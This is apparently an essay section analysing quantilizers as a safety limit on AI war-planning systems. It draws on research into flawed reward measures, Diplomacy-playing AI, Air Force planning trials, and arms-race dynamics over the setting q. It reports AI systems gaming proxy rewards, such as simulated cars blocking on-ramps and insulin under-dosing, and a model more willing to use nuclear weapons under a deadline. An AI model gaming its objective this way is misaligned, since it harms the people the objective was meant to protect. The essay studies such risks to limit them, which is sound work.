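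A headquarters could treat the total cap as a budget to divide among its choices. To keep the cap at 10 over four choices, it could set q to 0.56 each time. It could also use q = 0.2 for the opening plan and 0.5 for the first replacement, since 5 × 2 = 10, then take later plans directly from its officers. Plans not selected by score use none of the budget, so officers can keep adjusting a plan as they normally would.

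The budget has to last for the whole campaign, whose length is hard to predict. A commander who is losing will want to restart the count, but doing so would remove the protection when the staff is under the most pressure.

### When the best plans share the same error

Whole-plan selection gives little variety if all the highest-scoring plans depend on the same mistake. Suppose a map wrongly shows a large fuel depot as undefended. The top hundred plans might all head for it by different roads, and a random choice among them would change only the route. The probability cap would help only if staff plans rarely relied on the depot.

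*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* examines this problem for systems that move through a series of states, some of which report a false reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that many different policies can score highly by passing through a single such state if there are many ways to reach and leave it.

Their remedy is to make sure that the candidate policies get their rewards from different places. The system assigns each policy a separate group of states, all of which contribute substantially to its score. It picks one state at random from all the groups, then follows the policy that the state belongs to. This favors policies that collect rewards from many states, since such a policy would be very unlucky if all of them were false. If every candidate has a measured score of at least δ, and m of the N states in the groups are false, the average true score is at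 least

δ × (1 − m/N)

If the measured score is 0.8 and one state in 20 is false, the true score is at least 0.76. Everitt and colleagues call this version unsuitable for practical use, because the system would first have to estimate the value of every policy. The guarantee is also weak when a system spends most of its time traveling between rewarding places, as armies do.

They tested a simpler version on a small grid. One square had a reported reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good squares were each worth 0.9. The quantilizer explored the grid, picked a square at random from those whose reported reward passed a threshold, and stayed there. The table compares its average true reward over 100 runs with that of Q-learning, a standard method that seeks the highest reported reward.

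| Good squares | Q-learning | Quantilizer, best of three thresholds | Quantilizer, worst of three thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The quantilizer did much better when good squares were plentiful. Its results varied widely between runs because it sometimes settled on the false square.

These results don't transfer easily to war. The quantilizer had to visit every square before choosing, but an army can't try every option first. The mathematics also assumes that no early move can do permanent damage, and an army can't recover a division it has lost.

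### Limiting the situations a campaign reaches

A designer can also limit how often a system reaches each situation, instead of how often it gives each order. Vanessa Kosoy developed a theory of this in 2018, which she calls quantilal control. Each state of the world has a known score and an unknown penalty. The designer knows only the average penalty, k, that a trusted human policy would incur. The best guarantee then comes from the policy that maximizes

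average score − k × (largest ratio of time spent in any state to the time the human policy spends there)

If the system spends ten times as long in some state as the staff would, it loses 10k, just as a 0.1-quantilizer does in the single-choice guarantee. The policy usually has to include some randomness. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) proves that a computer can find the policy exactly in polynomial time, so the computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of states.

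The method's protection depends on what counts as a state. In the maintenance example, suppose the state records only whether the division postponed maintenance today. A system that postpones every day has a ratio of 10, and the calculation doesn't show that the trucks are about to fail. If the state also counts the postponements, ten in a row is a state the staff almost never reaches, and the ratio is ten billion. Recording the complete history would catch every harmful combination, but thirty yes-or-no decisions already have more than a billion possible histories. Kosoy's method also requires the probability that each order leads to each new state, which in a war depends on the enemy.

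In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested limits of this kind in simulations. They started each system from a reasonable base policy and trained it on a flawed measure, with a penalty for moving away from that base. The penalty compared either the actions that the system and the base policy took in each state, or how often the two reached each combination of state and action.

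The difference between limiting single actions and limiting the states reached is clearest in the simulation of diabetes treatment, where the flawed measure gave the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. At each moment, the trained system was only slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin. Over time, those small reductions moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The change barely counted against a limit on single actions, but it would have counted against a limit on the states reached.

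The table shows the true score (higher is better) in four of their five tasks. Both penalties use chi-squared divergence, which Huang and colleagues used to improve on best-of-n.

| Task | Flaw in the measure | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Counts average speed, not travel time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
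| Pandemic restrictions | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes treatment (thousands) | Puts insulin cost ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every system did worse than its base policy. In the traffic task, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move faster. The penalty on actions prevented the worst results but gave no improvement in the pandemic and diabetes tasks. The penalty on states and actions improved on the base policy in all four tasks other than chatbot training. In that fifth task, the two penalties are equivalent because the system gives only one answer.

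Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the measured and true rewards under the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions the two policies reach. If both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (measured gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If nothing becomes more than twice as common as under the base policy, χ² is at most 1. With a correlation of 0.8, any measured gain above 0.6 then guarantees a true improvement. If some things can become five times as common, χ² can be as high as 4, and the measured gain must exceed 1.2 to give the same guarantee. There is also a proof that almost no limit on actions alone can give such a guarantee.

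The experiments tested penalties rather than quantilizers, so applying the results to a quantilizer is an inference. They suggest that a military designer should compare the outcomes of simulated campaigns, such as how much ammunition remains and how many towns have water, as well as the orders the system gives. But Laidlaw and colleagues reported the penalty strength that gave the best true score for each method, and a military designer would have no true scores to use in choosing a penalty strength.

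### An enemy who learns how the system chooses

The guarantee still holds for a whole-campaign plan if the enemy would react to each move in the same way whoever ordered it. Any disastrous exchange is then at most 1/q times as likely as it would be under the staff's plans. The guarantee can fail if the enemy knows how the army selects its plans and prepares accordingly, since the same plan can then do more harm because a quantilizer chose it.

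Suppose a tenth of the staff's plans for an advance go through a town, and each of these would kill 20 civilians, whose deaths the score leaves out. The other plans go around the town and kill no civilians. The staff's plans kill 2 civilians on average, so the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer is 20. The road through the town is fastest, so the quantilizer takes it every time and reaches the limit exactly. If the enemy then learns that the system favors speed and puts a garrison in the town, the same advance kills 300 civilians, 15 times the supposed limit.

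The bound still holds if the designer recalculates it for this garrison. The staff's plans would now lead to an average of 30 deaths, so the bound is ten times that, or 300. The mistake was to use an average from a time when the enemy had no reason to defend that town so heavily.

To restore a useful limit, the army needs to estimate how many deaths staff plans would lead to against an enemy who knows the system. It could run exercises in which the opposing team gets the objective, the value of q and a copy of the imitation model. If the exercises produced an estimate of 30 deaths on average and the state would accept 100, q would have to be at least 0.3. The quantilizer would then take the road through the town at most a third of the time, and the enemy would have less reason to put a garrison there. But such exercises can only include responses that the opposing team thinks of.

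Keeping the method secret would help for a while, but an enemy who sees enough of the system's choices may work out what it favors. Research on auctions shows how much an opponent can gain from this. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) discusses bidders who use certain algorithms that learn from past rounds. A seller who exploits such an algorithm can take the whole value of what a bidder wins. Other learning algorithms prevent this. If every bidder uses one, the seller's average revenue can't exceed what the best standard auction would earn. The result covers single-item auctions, so it only suggests that designers might find similar protection for war planning.

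An enemy can also change what the system believes. Everitt and colleagues assume that the false rewards stay in the same places, and leave open what happens if the system's own actions can affect them. If 5 of 100 high-scoring targets are decoys, a random choice hits a decoy one time in 20. An enemy who saw which targets the system preferred could build 95 more decoys. About half the strikes would then hit decoys, and a limit based on their original share would no longer apply.

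### Many commands at once

Each headquarters in a large military might use its own quantilizer, and the total risk can be unacceptable even if every one stays within its cap. Suppose 20 commands each choose a plan every week, and one staff plan in 10,000 would start a wider war. If the commands draw directly from the staff plans, the chance of such a war is about 10 percent a year. If they use 0.1-quantilizers that raise the risk of each choice to 1 in 1,000, it is about 65 percent.

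In this case the total risk is still less than ten times what it was. The increase can be far greater if the danger comes from several commands acting together. Suppose 1 percent of the time each staff chooses an alarming plan, such as moving missile units toward a border. The other side tolerates one or two of these moves but treats three in the same week as preparation for an attack.

| How the 20 commands choose | Chance that each makes an alarming move | Chance of three or more in one week |
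|---|---|---|
| Staff plans | 1% | 0.1% |
| Separate 0.1-quantilizers | up to 10% | up to 32% |
| One 0.1-quantilizer for all 20 | varies | up to 1% |

This would happen about once in 19 years with staff plans, but could happen about every three weeks with separate quantilizers. The table assumes that the commands choose independently. If they all use the same objective and react to the same news, their alarming moves could coincide even more often.

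The last row shows how a shared headquarters could restore the bound. It would assemble many sets of 20 plans, each with one plan drawn from every command's base distribution, then rank the sets by combined score and choose one at random from the top tenth. No combination of plans could then be more than ten times as likely as it is under the staffs' base distributions. This is the same remedy as choosing a whole campaign plan, applied across commands instead of over time. It requires a single score for all 20 operations and enough time to choose them together.

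Without that coordination, each command would need a q of about 0.89 to keep the total cap at 10. If designers knew that only three simultaneous moves were dangerous, about 0.46 would be enough, but they seldom know which combinations matter. Commands could safely keep separate budgets if their operations couldn't affect one another, but that would be hard to show for two commands facing the same nuclear power.

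No headquarters can choose plans for both sides in a crisis. Suppose a war would begin only if two rival states made alarming moves on the same night, and each state's staff would independently do so 1 percent of the time. The chance of war would be 1 in 10,000. If both states used 0.1-quantilizers, it could rise to 1 in 100. Each system would have increased the risk of any plan by at most a factor of ten, but together they could increase the risk of war by a factor of 100. To keep the combined factor at ten, both states would have to agree to use a q of at least 0.32, and neither could easily check the other's setting.

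## How much strategic advantage would be given up?

A state that quantilizes over its staffs' war plans accepts weaker plans, because it seldom uses the best ones its staffs would write and never uses one that no staff would write. We can roughly calculate how much it loses by missing the best staff plans. The evidence on how much it loses by excluding plans that no staff would write is thinner and comes mostly from board games.

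### Better plans against a looser cap

In the earlier example, where the quality of staff plans followed a bell curve, each cut in q improved the chosen plan by less than the previous cut, while the limit on unmodeled cost kept growing. The table extends the comparison to much smaller values of q and gives the chosen plan's average quality in standard deviations above the staff's average. The third column instead assumes a heavy upper tail, in which the chance that a plan's quality exceeds x falls as 1/x³.

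| Plans kept | Gain on a bell curve | Gain with a heavy upper tail | Limit on unmodeled cost, as a multiple of the staff's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.80 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Best tenth | 1.75 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Best hundredth | 2.67 | 6.3 | 100 |
| Best thousandth | 3.37 | 15.6 | 1,000 |
| Single best of a million draws | 4.86 | 155 | 1,000,000 |

If plan quality follows a bell curve, a 0.1-quantilizer gets more than a third of the improvement that a search through a million staff plans would bring, with a limit on unmodeled cost 100,000 times lower than the search's. Narrowing the selection from the best tenth of plans to the best hundredth adds only 0.91 standard deviations, and narrowing it again to the best thousandth adds 0.70.

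If plan quality has a heavy tail, each tenfold cut in q multiplies the average quality of the chosen plans by about 2.15, however small q already is. The limit on cost still grows faster than quality does, but a state that stopped at q = 0.1 would give up nearly everything that a harder search could find.

The shape of the score distribution depends on what the score measures. Hours saved on a river crossing can't have much of an upper tail, because no crossing takes less than zero hours. A siege might have a longer tail, if most plans take about a month but one in 1,000 leads the garrison to surrender on the first day. Nobody seems to have measured the distribution for real staff plans, and seeing the tail would take thousands of scored plans.

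The table also assumes that the simulator ranks plans correctly. If simulated and real quality both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, every real gain in the bell-curve column is half as large, but the limit on unmodeled cost stays the same. An army with a poor simulator therefore gives up less by keeping q large.

A standard deviation of plan quality may not decide many battles, since luck, numbers, supply and the enemy's plan also matter. Suppose these other factors together vary three times as much as the quality of one side's plans, and that two equal sides using average staff plans would each win half the time. On the bell curve, one side's chance of winning rises to about 72 percent if it uses a 0.1-quantilizer, 81 percent with q = 0.01 and 87 percent with q = 0.001. The best of a million plans would raise it to about 95 percent, so the 0.1-quantilizer provides nearly half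 of that improvement.

### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Researchers have used the board game Diplomacy to test how much a program loses by playing like a person. Seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power and compete for 34 supply centers. They write their orders secretly and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack, and a player who gets no help rarely wins. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves.

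Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained a network to imitate human players. On each turn, their program took up to 30 of the moves the network rated most likely for each player, estimated where combinations of those moves would lead, and searched for a good reply. Some versions also had a KL penalty for moving away from the human distribution. Each version played 700 games against six copies of the imitation network.

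A mild penalty raised the program's score by about 5 percent over the same search without one and improved its predictions of human moves. With a stronger penalty, the program predicted human moves as accurately as the pure imitator did and still scored 1.4 times as much. In a mixed pool of eight programs, where an equal share would be about 14 percent, the imitator averaged 7.9 percent, search without a penalty 31.3 percent, and search with a mild penalty 32.9 percent.

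Ranking moves that people would plausibly make therefore helped a great deal in this game, which is encouraging for quantilizing. But even the version without a penalty chose only among those 30 likely moves, so we can't tell from the experiment how much stranger moves would have added. The method also has no probability cap, so the program can make a rare move every time that move is among the 30 and scores best.

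Jacob and colleagues found that a chess network trained to imitate fairly strong players was hundreds of rating points weaker than they were, apparently because it copied their moves without the planning behind them. With an added search that stayed close to human play, the networks won more than 85 percent of games against the same networks without it in both chess and Go, and predicted human moves better. If models that imitate military staffs have the same weakness, part of a quantilizer's gain will only make up for what the imitation lost. A 0.1-quantilizer's plans would average about 0.75 standard deviations better than the staff's, instead of 1.75, if the model's plans varied as much as the staff's but averaged one standard deviation worse.

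Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested programs against people. In 200 games, 62 people played anonymously, with one program and six people in each game. The players knew that a program was present but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the four programs finished as follows:

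| Program | How it used human play | Rank | Average score against people | Average score in a pool of programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Trained with a KL penalty toward human play | 1 | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Same, but with a wider range of penalties | 3 | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | Trained to beat an imitation of people | 6 | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | Not at all; trained only against itself | 32 | 13% | 13% |

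DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the same game, but with six other players DORA scored slightly less than an equal share. Starting from human play was not enough to fix this. A related agent that began by imitating humans and then trained without a penalty scored only 15 percent in the pool.

The tournament's error margins were wide, at about 4 percentage points for each of the top three programs. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the scores don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. BRBot had learned to predict human moves, but its own moves weren't kept close to human play. Diplodocus had only a very weak penalty for departing from human play after the first turn of each game. Some of the benefit may therefore come from predicting humans well rather than from playing like them.

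### Why cooperation may explain the result

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can learn to play well by practicing against itself. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this is no longer guaranteed when players need to cooperate. A group can cooperate by many conventions, but people use only a few, so a program that invents its own may offer help in a way that nobody recognizes.

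War includes both situations. An air battle resembles the two-player game, so restricting a program to human-like tactics could be a serious disadvantage, as it probably would have been for the program that beat an F-16 pilot in 2020. A coalition resembles the seven-player game. An allied division that can't tell why its neighbor has stopped may leave its own flank open, so a plan that its officers recognize has an advantage the simulator may not capture. Threats and offers to an enemy also work only if the enemy understands them.

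A state would therefore probably give up little advantage by quantilizing over alliance operations and crisis signals, and more by quantilizing over a duel between drones. This is an inference from one board game, but it suggests that quantilizing gives up the least advantage in the strategic decisions where unforeseen harm could be largest.

### Move 37

The best-known strong move that people would hardly ever make comes from Go, a game with no allies. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to several professional commentators but turned out to be excellent. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

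A 0.01-quantilizer over human moves would play move 37 at most 1 percent of the time, and a 0.1-quantilizer at most 0.1 percent. A quantilizer would need a q of 0.0001 to play it every time, and its expected unmodeled cost could then be up to 10,000 times that of the human players.

A network trained on human games did guide AlphaGo's search, and Jacob and colleagues explain that this works roughly like a KL penalty. The pull toward human moves weakens as the search examines more positions, so a rare move can win out if it keeps looking good. But a quantilizer's cap stays the same however long the search runs.

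It's hard to say how much of AlphaGo's strength depended on moves like this one. A quantilizer that never played them might still have won many games by choosing well among familiar moves. Go is also an unusually safe place to try strange ideas, because the rules cover everything that matters and a bad move hurts nobody. In war, officers know least about the hidden costs of the strangest plans.

A state could still adopt such ideas later. In peacetime, officers could let an unrestricted search propose new plans, try the promising ones in exercises, and teach the ones that work. Suppose this raised the share of staffs that would write a certain plan from one in 10,000 to one in 100. A 0.1-quantilizer could then choose that plan up to 10 percent of the time. Go professionals have adopted many openings that programs played first. For an army, the process would take months or years, and a watching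 enemy might learn the idea too.

### What the Air Force trials measured

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force compared planning software with human planners in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. Six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build the tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in DASH 2, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The table converts these figures to hourly rates and adds the DASH 3 results from Henley.

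| | Human teams | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, plans per hour | about 11 | about 4,500 |
| DASH 3, time to produce options | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
| DASH 3, plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool only) |

Not all of the software's DASH 2 plans would have worked. The general who described them to reporters said the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as people. Both can be true if the people's plans also had many errors, as they did in DASH 3.

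The 97 percent figure comes with several qualifications. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the colonel in charge said that the winning company had cleaned up all the spreadsheets and translated the written briefings into a form its software could use. People and software received the same 20 or so pages, but the people had to remember them under deliberate time pressure. Many of the problems involved space, cyber or naval operations, while most of the participants had trained for air operations. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.

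Picking the best of several tools after the trial also makes the software look somewhat better than it is, and the Air Force didn't publish results for the others. People added the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation couldn't fully include them. One participant called some of the output "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. The colonel said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action was one of 13 steps toward a plan that units could carry out. Richards and Arrington reasonably conclude that machines can produce usable options very fast once people have prepared the problem.

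The trials show that AI tools can plan much faster than a hurried staff and make far fewer errors. If each human plan had an independent 48 percent chance of being viable, a set of three would contain no viable plan about 14 percent of the time. A set of ten from the best tool would almost never lack a viable plan. That is a military advantage, but quantilizing would give up little of it. At the DASH 2 rate, a system could write 1,000 plans in about 13 minutes, slightly less than the people took to write three. Scoring them would take longer, and an imitation model might write more slowly than these tools.

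A viability score also measures only whether a plan could work, so a plan that barely works counts the same as a brilliant one. A quantilizer's designers would have reviewers discard the unworkable plans anyway, which would remove the gap between 48 and 97 percent. The trials didn't test whether the best machine plans would then beat the best tenth of the human plans.

Newer trials have mostly added evidence about speed. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, which identified objects, matched weapons or other capabilities to them and proposed courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a battle manager whose team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now finish five or six in that time. The analysis was still under way, but a colonel said early trends resembled the previous results. Henley's *DAF accelerates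 joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which describes a later trial, gives no figures for viability. It reports that future experiments will use game theory and problems with no perfect answer, which would come closer to testing how good the plans are.

An army could measure how much strategic advantage it loses by quantilizing if it ran its own exercise. One team would use plans drawn from the best tenth of staff plans, and another would use the highest-scoring plans from an unrestricted search. Both would fight the same human opponents. Umpires would record what each side won and what it broke, used up or left exposed. The exercise would be far more informative than counting viable plans.

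### Hiding the plan from an enemy

Quantilizing has the advantage of being harder to predict than a search for the single best plan, because it chooses at random. An enemy with similar software and good intelligence can work out the highest-scoring plan and prepare for it. An enemy can also use published doctrine to guess what a staff might do, but can't tell which of those plans a random choice will select.

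In the earlier example, a brigade had five possible plans for crossing a river. Suppose the enemy knows the probability of each plan and prepares for the most likely one, and that meeting a prepared enemy delays the brigade by 30 hours.

| How the brigade chooses | Average hours if the enemy doesn't prepare | Chance the enemy prepares for the right plan | Average hours if the enemy prepares |
|---|---|---|---|
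| Human staff | 55.1 | 40% | 67.1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 47.2 | 60% | 65.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 43 | 80% | 67 |
| Maximizer | 39 | 100% | 69 |

Against this enemy, the maximizer becomes the slowest of the four, and the quantilizer that keeps a quarter of the probability becomes the fastest. If preparation delayed the brigade by less than about 20 hours, the maximizer would still be the fastest. Lowering q makes the brigade's choice easier to guess, so the loss of surprise cancels part of the gain in speed.

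A maximizer that took the enemy's preparations into account would do better than any of these. It would choose among the three fastest plans with equal probability, and the crossing would take about 54 hours on average. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that strong Diplomacy players may also need to randomize to keep opponents from predicting their moves. So quantilizers aren't the only planners that randomize, and their mixture of plans isn't the best one for fooling an enemy. But the maximizer's mixture would make the fastest plan about 17 times as likely as it is among the staff's plans, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a plan at most 10 times as likely.

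A random draw does not hide everything. If every plan in the top tenth crosses within two miles of the bridge, the enemy can wait there. A plan that no staff would write could completely surprise an enemy waiting there. The random numbers must also stay secret, especially if they determine the system's choices for a whole campaign.

### A rival with a smaller q

A state might accept weaker plans in exchange for fewer disasters and then learn that its rival accepts no such limit. A simple game illustrates the pressure this creates. Two equal states each set q at 0.1 or 0.001. As before, plan quality follows a bell curve and everything else that affects the outcome varies three times as much, so a state with q = 0.001 beats one with q = 0.1 about 70 percent of the time.

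Suppose also that one in 10,000 of the plans that staffs write would set off a disaster for both states, and that these plans rank at the top. A state with q = 0.1 then has a 0.1 percent chance of choosing one, while a state with q = 0.001 has a 10 percent chance. Victory is worth 100 points and defeat is worth nothing. The last two columns give a state's average result if a disaster takes 100 or 1,000 points from each side.

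| This state's q | Rival's q | Chance this state wins | Chance of disaster | Result if disaster costs 100 | Result if disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.2% | 50 | 48 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 70% | 10% | 60 | −31 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 30% | 10% | 20 | −71 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% | 19% | 31 | −140 |

If a disaster is only as bad as victory is good, each state does better with the smaller q whatever its rival does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both lower q and end with 31 points instead of 50. If a disaster is ten times as bad, each state does better with q = 0.1 even against a rival that has lowered its own, because copying the rival would double the danger. The better choice changes when a disaster is a little more than twice as bad as victory is good.

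Restraint is less secure than the last column suggests, because real states could choose values of q in between. If a disaster subtracts 1,000 points, a state facing a rival at q = 0.1 does best at about 0.02. Its chance of winning rises to about 59 percent, and the total chance of disaster rises to only 0.6 percent. But the rival has the same reason to lower its q. When both are at 0.02, neither is more likely to win than before, and each averages about 40 points instead of 48. A state could lower q this way in small steps that each look sensible.

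### The case for lowering q, and for keeping it

Defeat can itself be a catastrophe, so a government that expects to be conquered will accept risks it would refuse in a minor war. The rule that q must be at least B/C allows for this, because a government that will tolerate a larger unmodeled cost, C, can use a smaller q. On that view, a state that lowers q in a desperate war is applying its own rule correctly.

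The game also assumes the worst case, in which disastrous plans score highest. If hidden disasters were unrelated to the score, a quantilizer would choose them as often as the staff does, once in 10,000 attempts, whatever the value of q. A state that kept q at 0.1 would then lose battles without reducing its risk of disaster. Even under the game's assumption, with the heavy-tailed distribution from the first table, a state at q = 0.001 would beat one at 0.1 almost every time. The harm from a disaster would have to be about five times the value of victory before q = 0.1 became the better choice.

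But a smaller q loosens the cap on harms to the state's own forces as well as on shared disasters. A rival that searches hard for the fastest advance may run out of shells, and a state that copies the rival's q risks the same mistakes. How often this would happen depends on how poorly the objective measures what each side wants, which neither side can know beforehand.

Plans can also be improved without lowering q. On the bell curve, raising the quality of all staff plans by 0.91 standard deviations helps as much as cutting q from 0.1 to 0.01. Better maps, more exercises and better-rested officers could all contribute, and the DASH 3 results suggest that there is a lot to gain when planners are tired and hurried. The cap stays at ten, but it is now relative to the improved plans, so someone has to check that these aren't more reckless than the old ones.

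A government that wants a lower limit for desperate wars should probably choose it in peacetime, rather than during a crisis, and say who has the authority to use it. In Payne's crisis games, a deadline made one model much more willing to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that pressure can worsen an AI system's plans even if q stays the same.

The best compromise may be to set different limits for different decisions. A state could search hard for supply routes or drone tactics, where the possible harm is small, and keep a large q for anything that might widen the war. It would then give up the most advantage in decisions where a disaster would do far more harm than victory would do good, and almost none in other decisions. Sorting decisions this way takes judgment, since a drone's tactics matter much more when it flies near a nuclear power's border.

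### What Washington and Beijing have said

Recent statements from the United States and China support both restraint and speed. In a January 2026 memo on military AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. If "alignment" has its usual meaning in AI research, of systems doing what people want, this is close to an argument for a small q.

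Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth also listed testing and evaluation among the barriers the department now treats as "operational risks". Choosing q responsibly takes thousands of test plans, and officials who must report monthly on how fast they deploy AI would find it hard to wait for them. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the policy for measuring success by adoption rate instead of reliability.

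Ten months later, the two governments appeared to agree to limit the autonomy of military AI. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

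Trump and Xi disagree about going further. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at their White House summit in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same division on the day they met in Shenzhen.

Human involvement would not limit q, because an officer can approve the top plan from an unrestricted search as easily as one from a quantilizer, and both would satisfy the agreement as Bessent describes it. The agreement is relevant mainly as a precedent, because two rivals racing to build better AI have said they can still accept a common restraint on its military use. They would need such a restraint to escape the prisoner's dilemma.

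Existing talks could also reduce the danger from a badly chosen plan. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI, a channel for discussing AI incidents, and a promise by the two militaries to conclude a crisis communication memorandum as soon as possible. If a quantilizer happened to choose an alarming troop movement, a quick explanation through such a channel might prevent a response, provided the other side believed it.

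### Checking a rival's setting

A treaty on q would be hard to verify because q is one software setting, and an operator could change it in seconds. Satellites can count missile silos, but a plan that a rival carries out looks the same from outside whether the system picked it from the best tenth or the best thousandth.

Inspectors who could rank a state's plans could detect cheating on q after a few exercises. Suppose a state promises to keep q at 0.1 but secretly uses 0.02, so that every plan it chooses ranks in the top 2 percent of its staff's work. If it kept its promise, a plan would rank that high one time in five, and three in a row would do so less than 1 percent of the time. But to rank the plans, the inspectors would need the state's objective and its imitation model, and an enemy who had both could predict much of what the state would do in a war.

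States could share less by building a separate model for inspection, based on old or fictional staff work, and running the real selection software on it. Each side could then check that the other's software draws from the promised fraction, without learning the other's current plans. The check would cover only the software that the inspectors saw, so a state that had passed every inspection could still install a different version once a war began.
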